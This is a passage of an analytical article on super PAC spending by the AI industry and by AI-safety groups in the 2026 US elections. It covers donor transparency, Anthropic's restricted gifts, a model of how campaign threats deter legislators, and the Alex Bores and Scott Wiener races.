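The groups had a good reason to avoid the subject of AI. Polls show that people in both parties distrust it, and 70 percent of Americans oppose building data centres near their homes, according to a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites. An advertisement praising a candidate for wanting fewer rules on AI could easily have lost that candidate votes. Political groups also normally choose the most persuasive subject, and those that favour AI safeguards did the same.

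Still, the practice keeps voters from judging the policy that the donors care about. Someone who saw the Gober advertisement learned that he supported Trump, but not whether he would vote to override state AI laws. Gober himself could easily find out who had paid for it and what they wanted. If he won, his win would be weak evidence that voters agreed with the donors on AI.

Build American AI did talk about AI, since its purpose was to promote federal AI rules in place of state ones. It claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up, or slightly more than a dollar per supporter. Many campaigns build mailing lists this way, and the people who signed up may sincerely support the cause, but the sign-ups aren't evidence that it had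 wide support before the advertisements ran.

Build American AI also paid for social media posts that did not disclose who had funded them. According to The Tech Oversight Project, which opposes the network, WIRED reported that the group had used outside firms to cultivate "left-of-center" influencers on TikTok and Instagram. The audiences included left-leaning women interested in lifestyle and family topics.

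### The network's defence

Moffatt and Vlasto argue that leadership in AI will decide the country's economic growth, national security and place in the world. In January 2026 they told NOTUS that lawmakers "can't afford to be distracted by demagoguery" that would make the United States fall behind. In April they said they judged candidates by their commitment to a national framework that "creates American jobs and protects the safety of users, families, and communities". In July their spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said the aim was "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

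Parts of this defence are reasonable. A single national standard has advantages, and people who want one are entitled to support candidates who agree. Leading the Future has been open about its general aim since its launch, and its super PACs name their donors. Public First has a weaker claim to openness, because the nonprofit at the centre of its network does not have to name its donors.

But the statements don't describe any rules the national framework would contain. A promise to protect "users, families, and communities" could mean controls on chatbots for children and leave out catastrophic risk, the subject of state AI safety laws. The network could answer this criticism by endorsing a specific federal standard for frontier developers. Until it does, candidates can accept its help and later vote for a moratorium without breaking any promise they made to get it.

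### Donors pull back

The coalition behind Leading the Future began to weaken well before the public knew. In February 2026 the network told the New York Times that the Brockmans' second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter, but it had not arrived by the end of the second. Brockman told an interviewer in May that he disagreed with some of the network's spending. In June he told OpenAI staff in a Slack message that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become for them, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time".

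The Times published the message on September 30. Stan's account gives good reason to think staff objections mattered. OpenAI employees had criticised the gift, and Brockman's own explanation was about its effect on them. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future. Guardrails Alliance later said pressure from inside and outside the company had changed Brockman's mind, though it had an obvious interest in claiming the victory.

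The employees had a lot of influence for the $200,000 involved, which was less than a hundredth of the $25 million that Brockman withheld. OpenAI depends on people whom its competitors would gladly hire, so the employees had a kind of power over Brockman that most voters don't have.

In early October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A few days later, Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said his boss regretted giving to the operation, according to Hashim and Irwin. Leading the Future reported no new donations in its third-quarter filing on October 15.

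Conway's $500,000 was about 1 percent of what the super PACs raised in 2025, so his regret made little difference to their budget. It probably mattered more as a signal to Democrats, because he was the network's best-known Democratic donor. Hashim and Irwin think Leading the Future repeated a mistake of the crypto industry's super PAC by courting donors from both parties and then alienating some with partisan moves.

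Altman's remark is harder to interpret. He is not among the donors in Leading the Future's filings, and by October OpenAI had good reason to distance itself from an unpopular group. But he had little to gain from saying that the industry's money had failed if he thought it was succeeding. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, had predicted in January that Leading the Future would struggle to overcome the public backlash against AI. He argued that everyone has a view on AI, so "you can't just hope to co-opt a complacent public".

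The lack of new donations in the third quarter doesn't prove that donors had refused to give. Leading the Future had $31.5 million at the end of June, after sending $10 million to each of its party arms that spring, so it had no urgent need to ask for more. It finished the election with just over $20 million unspent, so the missing $25 million did little to limit what the network could do in 2026, though it leaves less for the next election. Andreessen and Horowitz, who have supplied most of the money so far, are not among the reported defectors and could replace the Brockmans' share themselves.

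## Safety-aligned groups and their money

Leading the Future faced organised opposition within months of its launch. Public First, the largest opposing network, set out to counter its influence, as Sledge reports. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads its Democratic arm, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads its Republican arm, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Carson is also president of ARI, which campaigned against the June draft of the Obernolte-Trahan bill.

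Public First's stated aims are more specific than Leading the Future's. It wants to preserve states' power to regulate AI, protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and require developers of advanced models to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing, according to The Texas Tribune.

Its candidates don't always share those aims. The Republican arm spent about $905,000 supporting Alexandra Mealer, a House candidate in Texas. She told the Tribune that she favoured "uniform regulations across the country" and looked forward to helping write President Trump's AI framework into law. Under that framework, Congress would override state AI laws.

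### Where Public First's money comes from

The nonprofit Public First Action funds most of the network. The table combines the nonprofit's own fundraising claim with FEC data from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

| Group | Legal form | Purpose | Raised by September 30, 2026 | Part that came from the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | Nonprofit | Public education and policy campaigns; funds the super PACs | More than $80 million by June 30, by its own account | |
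| Public First | Super PAC | Funds the two party arms | $4.9 million | $1.0 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Super PAC | Democratic candidates | $20.7 million | $15.4 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Super PAC | Republican candidates | $8.4 million | $7.9 million |

The three super PACs' receipts add up to $34.1 million, but that counts about $4.4 million twice, because the Public First super PAC passed it on to the party arms. The network's super PACs therefore took in about $29.7 million from outside. The nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors, gave about $24.3 million of that, or 82 percent.

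No public filing confirms the nonprofit's claim, so it deserves the same caution as Leading the Future's announced $125 million. Carson told the New York Times in February that his group had raised nearly $50 million. When Transformer later asked whether Carson meant the nonprofit or the super PACs, a spokesman did not answer. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the total had passed $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from the previous ten days. Organisers attributed the surge to anger at the industry's spending against candidates who favour regulation.

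### Anthropic's gifts and their terms

Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on February 12. The announcement mentioned no limit on how the group could use the money, and the press assumed it would pay for election advertising. A Bloomberg Government report that day was headlined *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

The public learned in April that Anthropic had restricted the gift "from being used to influence federal elections", in a spokesperson's words. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that the company disclosed the restriction only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors.

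On July 21, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million gift, bringing the total to $40 million, and stated that neither gift could help elect any candidate "for federal, state, or local office". In April, a spokesperson had mentioned only federal elections when describing the restriction on the first gift. Either the spokesperson left something out or Anthropic tightened the terms later. If the first gift originally allowed spending on state elections, it could have helped or hurt the legislators who write state AI safety laws.

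The restriction might reflect a principle, but it also protects Anthropic from complaints under the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Perplexity, a government contractor, gave the Leading the Future network $100,000 through a technically separate company, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

Public First Action has to keep its election spending below about half of its total spending, so money it can't spend on elections may still let it spend more of its other money on them. With only $30 million from donors other than Anthropic, it could spend just under $15 million on elections. If it also received Anthropic's $40 million and spent all of that on public education, its total spending could reach $70 million, and it could spend the entire $30 million on elections. Public First Action may not have needed the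 higher limit, because it says it had raised more than $60 million from other donors by the end of June.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gave $1 million of his own to the Public First super PAC. The super PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, including his gift, and sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios. His gift carried no restriction against election advertising, so it helped pay for ads that Anthropic's gifts could not fund. Like Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave in his own name while leading a company with a large stake in the rules, though he and his wife gave 25 times as much.

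Anthropic also set up a company PAC, AnthroPAC, in April. It gives to candidates of both parties and relies on voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

### Donations by AI company employees

At least 16 people gave about $4.3 million directly to Public First's three super PACs by the end of September. Six Anthropic employees, including Amodei, gave more than three-quarters of it. The largest donors after Amodei were Anthropic's Peter Lofgren, who gave about $1 million, and Jan Leike, who leads alignment research there and gave $600,000 across the three committees.

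Employees of Anthropic's competitors gave too. Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave $250,000, and Todor Markov of Meta Superintelligence Labs gave $50,000 to each party arm. These gifts are hard to explain as attempts to help their employers, because Meta was putting $65 million into its own super PACs at the time and Google had lobbied for a moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic's employees were not giving against their employer's position, and any who hold Anthropic shares could gain if the rules it prefers helped the company.

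### Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together

The super PAC Guardrails Alliance is one of two newer groups that set out to punish candidates who accept the AI industry's support. According to Blavity, the progressive organisers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched it in June 2026 with backing from tech workers and labour unions. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the group presents itself as a populist movement that runs on small donations, though its funders also include two teachers' unions. Hashim and Irwin found that by mid-October it had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported, and had just reported $1.65 million in new donations.

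Tomorrow Together works for Democrats. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads it with Karthik Ganapathy. By mid-October it had announced $4 million in spending, according to Hashim and Irwin. Later that month it entered Senate races, spending $2.5 million on advertisements against Republicans Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, as Gold reported in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (2026). After the election it began a project on how to address voters' concerns about AI before the 2028 presidential race, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

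Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together disagree with Public First about strategy. Public First wants both parties to support rules for frontier developers, so it pays for Republican campaigns. The other two groups want to make AI money a political liability and see the power of the people who control AI as the main problem, which is why Gage classes them as "AI Populists". Public First could therefore help a Republican who supports state AI safety laws while Tomorrow Together worked to elect a Democratic opponent.

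### Election spending and advocacy

Much of the safety camp's work doesn't involve elections. Advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and ARI campaigns on bills in Congress. The group Who Decides organises people but doesn't spend money on candidates. Public First Action itself announced a $15 million project in July to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

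Anthropic's $40 million can pay for work like this, but education can be hard to distinguish from campaigning. Public First Action ran an advertisement that said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked voters to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". The advertisement may count as education under tax law because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote, but a candidate would still welcome it. Build American AI, the nonprofit on Leading the Future's side, can run the same kind of advertisement.

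The law treats the two kinds of spending differently, and totals should keep them separate. By the end of September, Public First Action had given its super PACs less than a third of the $80 million it claimed to have raised. Counting the full amount in the camp's election budget would greatly exaggerate what it spent to influence voters, but leaving it all out would miss advertising that praises politicians by name.

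### The two networks compared

The table compares only the networks' super PACs, whose accounts are public. It leaves out transfers within each network.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by September 30, 2026 | About $76 million | About $30 million |
| Spent for and against candidates in the 2026 elections | About $28 million | About $26 million |
| Donors named in filings | At least 7, of whom 4 gave nearly everything | At least 16, who gave about $4.3 million |
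| Share of receipts from a nonprofit with unnamed donors | None known | 82 percent |

Leading the Future raised two and a half times as much as Public First but spent about the same amount. When other groups are included, Gage counts more independent expenditures by safety and populist super PACs ($44.4 million up to November 6) than by the industry side ($27.9 million). Hashim and Irwin's October figure for Leading the Future alone was $28.4 million, higher than Gage's industry total, so the trackers differ slightly in what they count.

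Groups other than Public First accounted for about $18 million of the safety camp's total. Besides Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, Gage lists You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, and Dream NYC, whose donors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

These federal figures omit Meta's $65 million for state elections and any money from Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that supports the Trump administration's AI policy. Its leader, the former White House aide Taylor Budowich, said it planned to spend $100 million, though that doesn't confirm it has the money. Safety-aligned groups matched the industry in federal races, but it is unclear whether they matched it in total resources.

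### Does it give politicians cover?

Supporters of the safety groups see their money as a way to offset some of the industry's influence. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave Public First $500,000. He told Transformer that the industry's super PAC had motivated him and that he wanted to "counteract as much of that" as he could.

Safety-aligned super PACs could have an effect even without spending money. If legislators who sponsor safety bills believe a super PAC would spend millions defending them, the industry's threat to spend against them is less of a deterrent.

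Between February and April, that belief rested partly on reporters' mistaken assumption that Anthropic's $20 million was available for elections, which neither the company nor Public First corrected. Transformer suggested that the ambiguity helped Public First by making it look like a credible rival to Leading the Future, and said the group might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". Public First answered that criticism with its later spending, but voters and candidates had still been relying on false information about who was paying for what.

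The help was also very uneven. Jobs and Democracy spent $15 million of its $18.5 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Public First also helped Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. Prominent sponsors of state AI laws could therefore expect support when they ran for Congress, but little-known state legislators had much less reason to. The network's federal filings list only candidates for Congress, while Meta's money is aimed at state elections.

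### Is safety money also industry money?

According to Citation Needed, critics suggest that Anthropic promotes rules that would help its business. In a New Republic article on Public First's spending in an Ohio congressional race, Houghtaling asked what super PACs "backed by AI giant Anthropic" were really after (*What All the AI Spending in This Ohio District Race Is Really About*, 2026). The suspicion has an economic basis, because a law requiring detailed safety plans costs little for a company that already publishes them, while a competitor with weaker practices has to hire people, run more tests and perhaps delay a release.

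Anthropic responded to this charge in its February announcement, arguing that good rules bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less" and should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. The second point answers the common complaint that regulation protects large companies from start-ups, since the three state AI safety laws exempt small developers from their main duties. It doesn't address whether regulation gives Anthropic an advantage over OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI.

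The table shows the likely effects on Anthropic of four policies it has backed. Looking at each policy separately makes it easier to judge whether the company's support reflects principle or self-interest.

| Policy | Likely cost to Anthropic | Possible commercial benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Low, because it already publishes them | Competitors with weaker plans must do more |
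| Yearly outside audits, as in Illinois | Fees, and outsiders reading its unredacted documents | Competitors may be less prepared |
| Government power to slow or block dangerous models | Potentially very high | A regulator might block a competitor instead |
| Tighter limits on chip exports and on distillation | Low | Weaker Chinese competitors and fewer copies of its models |

Anthropic might support safety plans and export limits out of principle or commercial interest, so its support for them is weak evidence of its motive. Its support for a government power to block models is better evidence of principle, because an order to block one of its models could reduce its revenue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) puts that revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. If an order cost Anthropic 1 percent of three months' revenue, it would lose about $80 million,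 twice what it gave Public First Action.

But a company risks little by endorsing a costly rule that is unlikely to pass. In 2024, when SB 1047 was close to passing in California, Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove most penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. Its position in 2026 is much stricter. The company may have changed its mind because models have become more capable, as it claimed in its July announcement, or it may now expect to satisfy a regulator more easily than its competitors can.

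The coming Congress will offer a better test of Anthropic's motives. The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt a model in an emergency. If the bill gets close to a vote, commercial interest will become a less convincing explanation for Anthropic's lobbying if the company fights to keep that power, and a more convincing one if it asks for exceptions that suit its own products. OpenAI's support for outside audits in Illinois should be tested the same way.

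For most of Public First's election money, nobody outside the network can tell whether it is industry money. By the network's own figures, Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter of the nonprofit's money in June and at most 40 percent after the July gift, although Citation Needed describes Public First as "funded chiefly" by the company. If the nonprofit obeyed Anthropic's terms, other people or companies supplied all of the $24.3 million that it sent to super PACs. The public doesn't know who they are, and they could be philanthropists with no stake in AI or investors in Anthropic.

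Public First lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue but is secretive about its own donors. In April, Transformer found that the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to super PACs, and by September the amount had more than quadrupled. Cohen defended the arrangement as "pretty standard", and it is common in Washington. But the industry's network is more transparent in this respect, because Leading the Future's super PACs name the people who pay for their election advertising.

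### What about people without millions?

Campaign Legal Center objects to both camps, arguing that ordinary people's concerns are "drowned out" when a few companies and investors dominate the debate about how to regulate them. The donor lists give this some support. The smallest gift in the Public First super PAC's filings is $150, from an employee of the radio company iHeartMedia, while Amodei's gift was more than 6,600 times as large.

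Safety groups can answer that they are spending on behalf of a majority. Anthropic cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and Carson has argued that his side needs less money because the public already agrees with it. By this argument, their advertising brings policy closer to what voters want. Leading the Future can't make that argument as easily, but it can say that voters also want jobs and economic growth, and that its donors have as much right to speak as Anthropic's employees do.

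However, majority support for "more regulation" doesn't show which regulations voters want. Voters worry about jobs, electricity bills and children's safety, which the state AI safety laws don't cover. Large donors can decide which concerns get a national campaign, and Public First's donors have mostly chosen the risks from the most powerful models. The donors may be right about the danger, but few voters had any part in the choice.

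Guardrails Alliance comes closest to an answer, because unions represent many people who could not afford a large donation. But it is still a super PAC and depends on the same court rulings as Leading the Future. Safety groups that want to keep up with the industry's spending have a practical reason to use those rulings while they last, and they can still support limits that would apply to everyone.

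## Spending meant to deter: Alex Bores and other authors of state laws

Leading the Future put more than a quarter of its election spending into defeating one candidate, Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Spending like this can help put sympathetic candidates into office and keep critics out. It can also deter other politicians from taking the same position as the one under attack.

The only way to tell whether spending deterred other politicians is to look at what they did afterwards, not at who won. Suppose a legislator who sponsored an AI bill normally wins by 20 points, but wins by only 2 after a super PAC spends $8 million against her. Her colleagues may decide that no AI bill is worth that risk, in which case the spending worked even though she kept her seat. If she loses, but her colleagues blame a scandal or notice that the attacks made her famous, they may keep sponsoring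 AI bills.

### Fairshake's campaigns in 2024

Piper (2026) explains in *The crypto playbook doesn't work for AI* that Leading the Future took its model from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz had also funded. In February 2024, Fairshake began spending $10 million on advertisements attacking the integrity of Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California who had voted against bills the industry wanted. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), the industry took her primary loss as proof that attacking enemies worked as well as supporting friends. Fortune (2024) reported that Porter blamed an "onslaught of billionaires" and that a spokesperson for one of the crypto super PACs thanked her for the credit.

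Fairshake then spent more than $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and often criticised the crypto industry. He lost, and ran for the Senate again in 2026. According to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026), by May of that year he had softened his position on crypto, and Fairshake had not said whether it would oppose him again. That gave him a reason not to provoke it. Brown may have had other reasons for the change, but his case is the best available sign that a super PAC's attack can change a politician's behaviour.

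Fairshake's advertisements mostly avoided crypto and focused on the candidates. A former employee of Coinbase, a crypto exchange that helped fund the group, said its work was "about hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection", according to Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024).

Fairshake probably did not deserve all the credit it received. It claimed part of the credit for the primary defeats of Representatives Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush, though it spent only $2 million against Bowman and $1.4 million against Bush, and the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC also opposed both. AIPAC spent money in all 29 races that Fairshake's main super PAC targeted, according to Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, and some crypto insiders privately doubted that their money had made the difference. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that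 Donald Trump carried by eleven, so he might have lost anyway. But a reputation for ending careers can deter politicians even if it is inaccurate.

### The logic of a threat

In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), the economists Chamon and Kaplan asked why industries give politicians so little money compared with what they gain from policy. In 1998, the US sugar programme was worth about $1 billion to the sugar industry, which gave only $2.8 million in contributions over that two-year election cycle. Chamon and Kaplan proposed that visible contributions are the tip of an iceberg, and that much of an industry's influence comes from money it could give to a politician's opponent but never does.

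Their model has two candidates and an interest group that wants a policy voters dislike. A candidate who supports the policy loses votes, but campaign money can win votes back. The group tells both candidates in advance how its contributions will depend on their positions.

Suppose the group gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate and threatens to give $10,000 to her opponent if she refuses to support its policy. She will concede as much as she would for an ordinary gift of $12,000, because she gains $2,000 and avoids facing another $10,000. The weaker candidate will concede about as much as he would for an $8,000 gift, because the group can raise its gift to his rival from $2,000 to $10,000 if he refuses. The group gets concessions for $2,000 that would otherwise have cost it $20,000.

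A group can also use the same reserve to threaten many politicians at once, because it spends nothing on those who give in. The sugar industry's PACs held about $800,000 in reserve. If they could have threatened to spend all of it in each of the 435 House races, their threats would have totaled $348 million. But each PAC could give a candidate only $10,000 per election cycle, which greatly reduced the amount they could threaten to spend. Chamon and Kaplan note that independent expenditures have no such limit, so a super PAC can threaten any one candidate with its whole reserve.

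The economists' data on House campaigns from 1984 to 1990 fit the model. PACs that gave to both parties rarely gave to both candidates in the same race, and they favoured candidates who were going to win easily. But groups that only want access to the winner would do the same, so the pattern doesn't prove that the PACs were making threats.

If the model applies to AI, the $31.5 million that Leading the Future held at the end of June 2026 could have influenced politicians without being spent. But the model assumes that politicians believe the threat, and it doesn't include a rival group. A new super PAC may need to attack somebody before anyone believes its threats, and Public First promised to defend the people Leading the Future attacked.

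### When a legislator drops a bill

A simple condition shows when a threat should work. A legislator drops a bill when

q × d × V > b

In the table, q is the chance that the super PAC will target the bill's sponsor, and d is how much an attack would reduce the sponsor's chance of winning. V is the value of the seat to the legislator, including any hope of higher office, and b is the value of the bill to the legislator, including any votes and donations it might bring. If V is 100 and b is 2, the legislator would accept a drop of two percentage points in the chance of winning in exchange for the bill. The numbers in the table are invented.

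| Situation | q | d | V | q × d × V | b | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat with no opposition | 20% | 15 points | 100 | 3 | 2 | Drop the bill |
| Allies promise to spend in the sponsor's defence | 20% | 5 points | 100 | 1 | 2 | Keep it |
| News coverage reveals who is paying and makes the sponsor popular | 20% | 10 points | 100 | 2 | 4 | Keep it |
| Super PAC rarely targets sponsors | 1% | 15 points | 100 | 0.15 | 2 | Keep it |

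Counter-spending reduces d. Publicity can too, because voters may distrust an advertisement once they know who paid for it. Publicity can also raise b by making the bill a source of votes and donations. In an extreme case, d becomes negative and the attack helps its target.

But counter-spending can backfire by letting opponents call the sponsor a tool of rich donors, which can raise d again. News coverage of an attack can also backfire by frightening legislators who had never heard of the super PAC, raising their estimate of q.

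Most state legislators probably face a low chance of being targeted. Another four campaigns on the scale of the one against Bores would have used up Leading the Future's June reserve, and the country has more than 7,000 state legislators. State races cost much less, so the same money could cover more of them, but the threat is still greatest for a bill's lead sponsor, especially one who plans to run for Congress. The threat is also more likely to deter a legislator who mildly likes a bill than one who has spent years on it.

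### The primary in New York's 12th district

Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer, ran for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the June 23, 2026 primary would almost certainly win the seat.

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target, citing his sponsorship of the RAISE Act, according to Common Dreams. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* reports that the group announced this in November 2025, before Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the bill. The legislature had passed the bill in June, so Bores could no longer withdraw it, but attacking him could still influence Hochul's decision, keep him out of Congress or warn other legislators.

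Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores, told The New Republic that the industry wanted to show members of Congress that regulating it meant "complete political destruction". Leading the Future answered that it did not oppose regulation and that Anthropic's allies had started the spending war. By the spring the group had accepted the weaker RAISE Act that Hochul signed, but it still called Bores's views extreme, according to Newsday (2026).

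#### The advertisements

The advertisements against Bores attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that supplies US immigration authorities, and left out his work on AI safety, according to his supporters. Bores said he had left Palantir because of its work on immigration enforcement. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of the backers of Leading the Future, the group behind the advertisements.

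Bores's allies made the attack an issue. Guardrails Alliance ran two videos about how badly AI billionaires wanted to stop him. His opponents replied by criticising the money on his side. At a debate, Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblyman, said that Bores was telling "half the story" because Anthropic was spending $1 million to elect him and a crypto billionaire $3.5 million, according to Fortune (2026). The billionaire was Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic had barred Public First from using the company's gifts for elections, so Lasher may have meant the $1 million that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave personally.

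Jack Schlossberg, a rival candidate and grandson of President John F. Kennedy, told Bores that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores's rivals would not have had this argument without the counter-spending.

#### How much each side spent

The attacks on Bores began months before most of the money in his defence arrived. By February 19, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against him, while Public First was just entering the race with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Jobs and Democracy PAC is Public First's Democratic arm. Its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on June 10, puts its spending on the race up to then at about $3.9 million. It had spent at least $13 million by the end of the race.

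Most of this support therefore came after many state legislatures had finished their 2026 sessions. A legislator deciding in February whether to sponsor an AI bill would have seen the spending against Bores but not how much would be spent to support him.

Published totals for the race differ by several million dollars, partly because they cover different groups.

| Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Total | Groups included |
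|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | Not given separately | Not given separately | $21.3 million | The two main networks |
| Stan | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million | About $23 million | The two main networks |
| Rogelberg | $8 million | $19 million | $27 million | The two main networks and other pro-safety groups |

The $27 million figure comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). It is $4 million to $6 million higher than the other two totals because it includes spending by groups such as Larsen's You Can Push Back, Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance.

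The $21.3 million and $23 million totals cover the same two networks but include different amounts for Public First. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.1 million from Sledge's $21.3 million leaves about $13 million for Public First, which matches the figure in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). Stan reports about $15 million.

Repeated entries may explain the difference between trackers' totals. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* lists six digital advertising purchases by Jobs and Democracy between June 15 and 17, each for exactly $294,142. These may be separate purchases, or some may be repeat reports of the same one. Counting only one would give a total about $1.5 million lower than counting all six.

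None of these totals includes the $10 million that a super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, spent to support Lasher. By early June, Bores's campaign had also received $186,000 directly from Anthropic employees and $57,500 from OpenAI employees, according to Transformer. OpenAI's president was paying to defeat him. The race was the second most expensive House primary on record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

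#### Lasher's win

Lasher won with 39.1 percent of the vote to Bores's 35.0 percent, according to an Associated Press count cited in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Schlossberg finished a distant third.

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, had said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way". Leading the Future's campaign achieved very little as a way of selecting legislators. It had kept Bores, a prominent critic, out of Congress, but the seat was going to another supporter of the RAISE Act, the law it had attacked Bores for.

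It is hard to know whether Bores lost because of the $8 million. He would have won if just over 2 percent of voters had switched to him from Lasher. But Lasher had Nadler's backing as well as Bloomberg's money, and Rogelberg reports that Lasher was expected to win. Some voters may also have disliked Bores's work for Palantir without being prompted by an ad.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the pro-regulation group Encode AI, argues in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that the attack helped Bores. He said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". The attack clearly brought Bores attention and money, but his rise doesn't show that he gained more from the backlash than he lost from the attacks. Leading the Future got involved early in the campaign,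 when a little-known assemblyman would probably have polled poorly anyway, and Bores then had $19 million of advertising in his favour.

The race offers mixed lessons for other legislators. Bores lost, but he came close, became nationally known and attracted more than twice as much money as the super PAC spent against him. However, Adam Kovacevich, who founded the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the two sides were unlikely to fight another battle like it soon. If he is right, the next sponsor Leading the Future attacks may have much less support.

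### Scott Wiener's race in San Francisco

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, so he had as long a record on AI safety as Bores. He ran in 2026 for the San Francisco congressional seat Nancy Pelosi was leaving. If Leading the Future wanted to punish legislators for writing state AI safety laws, he was an obvious target.

Yet the network does not seem to have attacked him. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu after the June primaries lists 28 candidates the network had supported and names only Bores as one it had opposed. Kovacevich also said in late June that the New York race was the only one so far in which the two sides of the AI industry had fought.

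Wiener had raised nearly $3.5 million by April, compared with about $456,000 for Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, according to KQED (2026). A super PAC called Families for an Affordable SF had spent more than $260,000 supporting him by the end of March, as Gazetteer SF reported. His donors included Larsen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator.

Wiener's best-funded opponent was Saikat Chakrabarti, a former tech engineer who paid for most of his own campaign. According to New India Abroad, Chakrabarti accused Wiener of weakening California's AI rules after meeting industry lobbyists, and said an AI super PAC was backing him as a reward. Public First did support Wiener, but it favours stronger safeguards, so it is unlikely to have been rewarding him for weakening the rules.

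Chakrabarti spent at least $8.8 million and finished third in the June 2 primary with 18 percent of the vote, according to Mission Local (2026). Wiener and Chan advanced to the general election. Chan conceded on November 4, with Wiener leading 55.5 percent to 44.5 percent (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*).

Wiener's win is weak evidence of how voters judge AI safety laws, because he had led the race from early on and he and his opponent, both Democrats, disagreed about many other things. His case is more useful for showing that writing a state AI safety law does not automatically bring an attack, even for the author of the toughest bill.

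Leading the Future may have left him alone for several reasons. He was well known and the favourite, so an attack would have been expensive and likely to fail. Wealthy technology donors also had reasons unrelated to AI to prefer him, such as his opposition to a tax on California's billionaires, which The Intercept (2026) reported. Bores was little known and must have looked easier to make an example of.

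Wiener nevertheless used the possibility of an attack to raise money, warning in one appeal, "They will spend whatever it takes to stop us." The local news site 48 Hills (2026) called this "totally false", arguing that right-wing and dark money groups would much rather have Wiener in Congress than Chan. A threat deters candidates less if it brings them donations, whether or not the danger is real.

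### How other legislators have reacted

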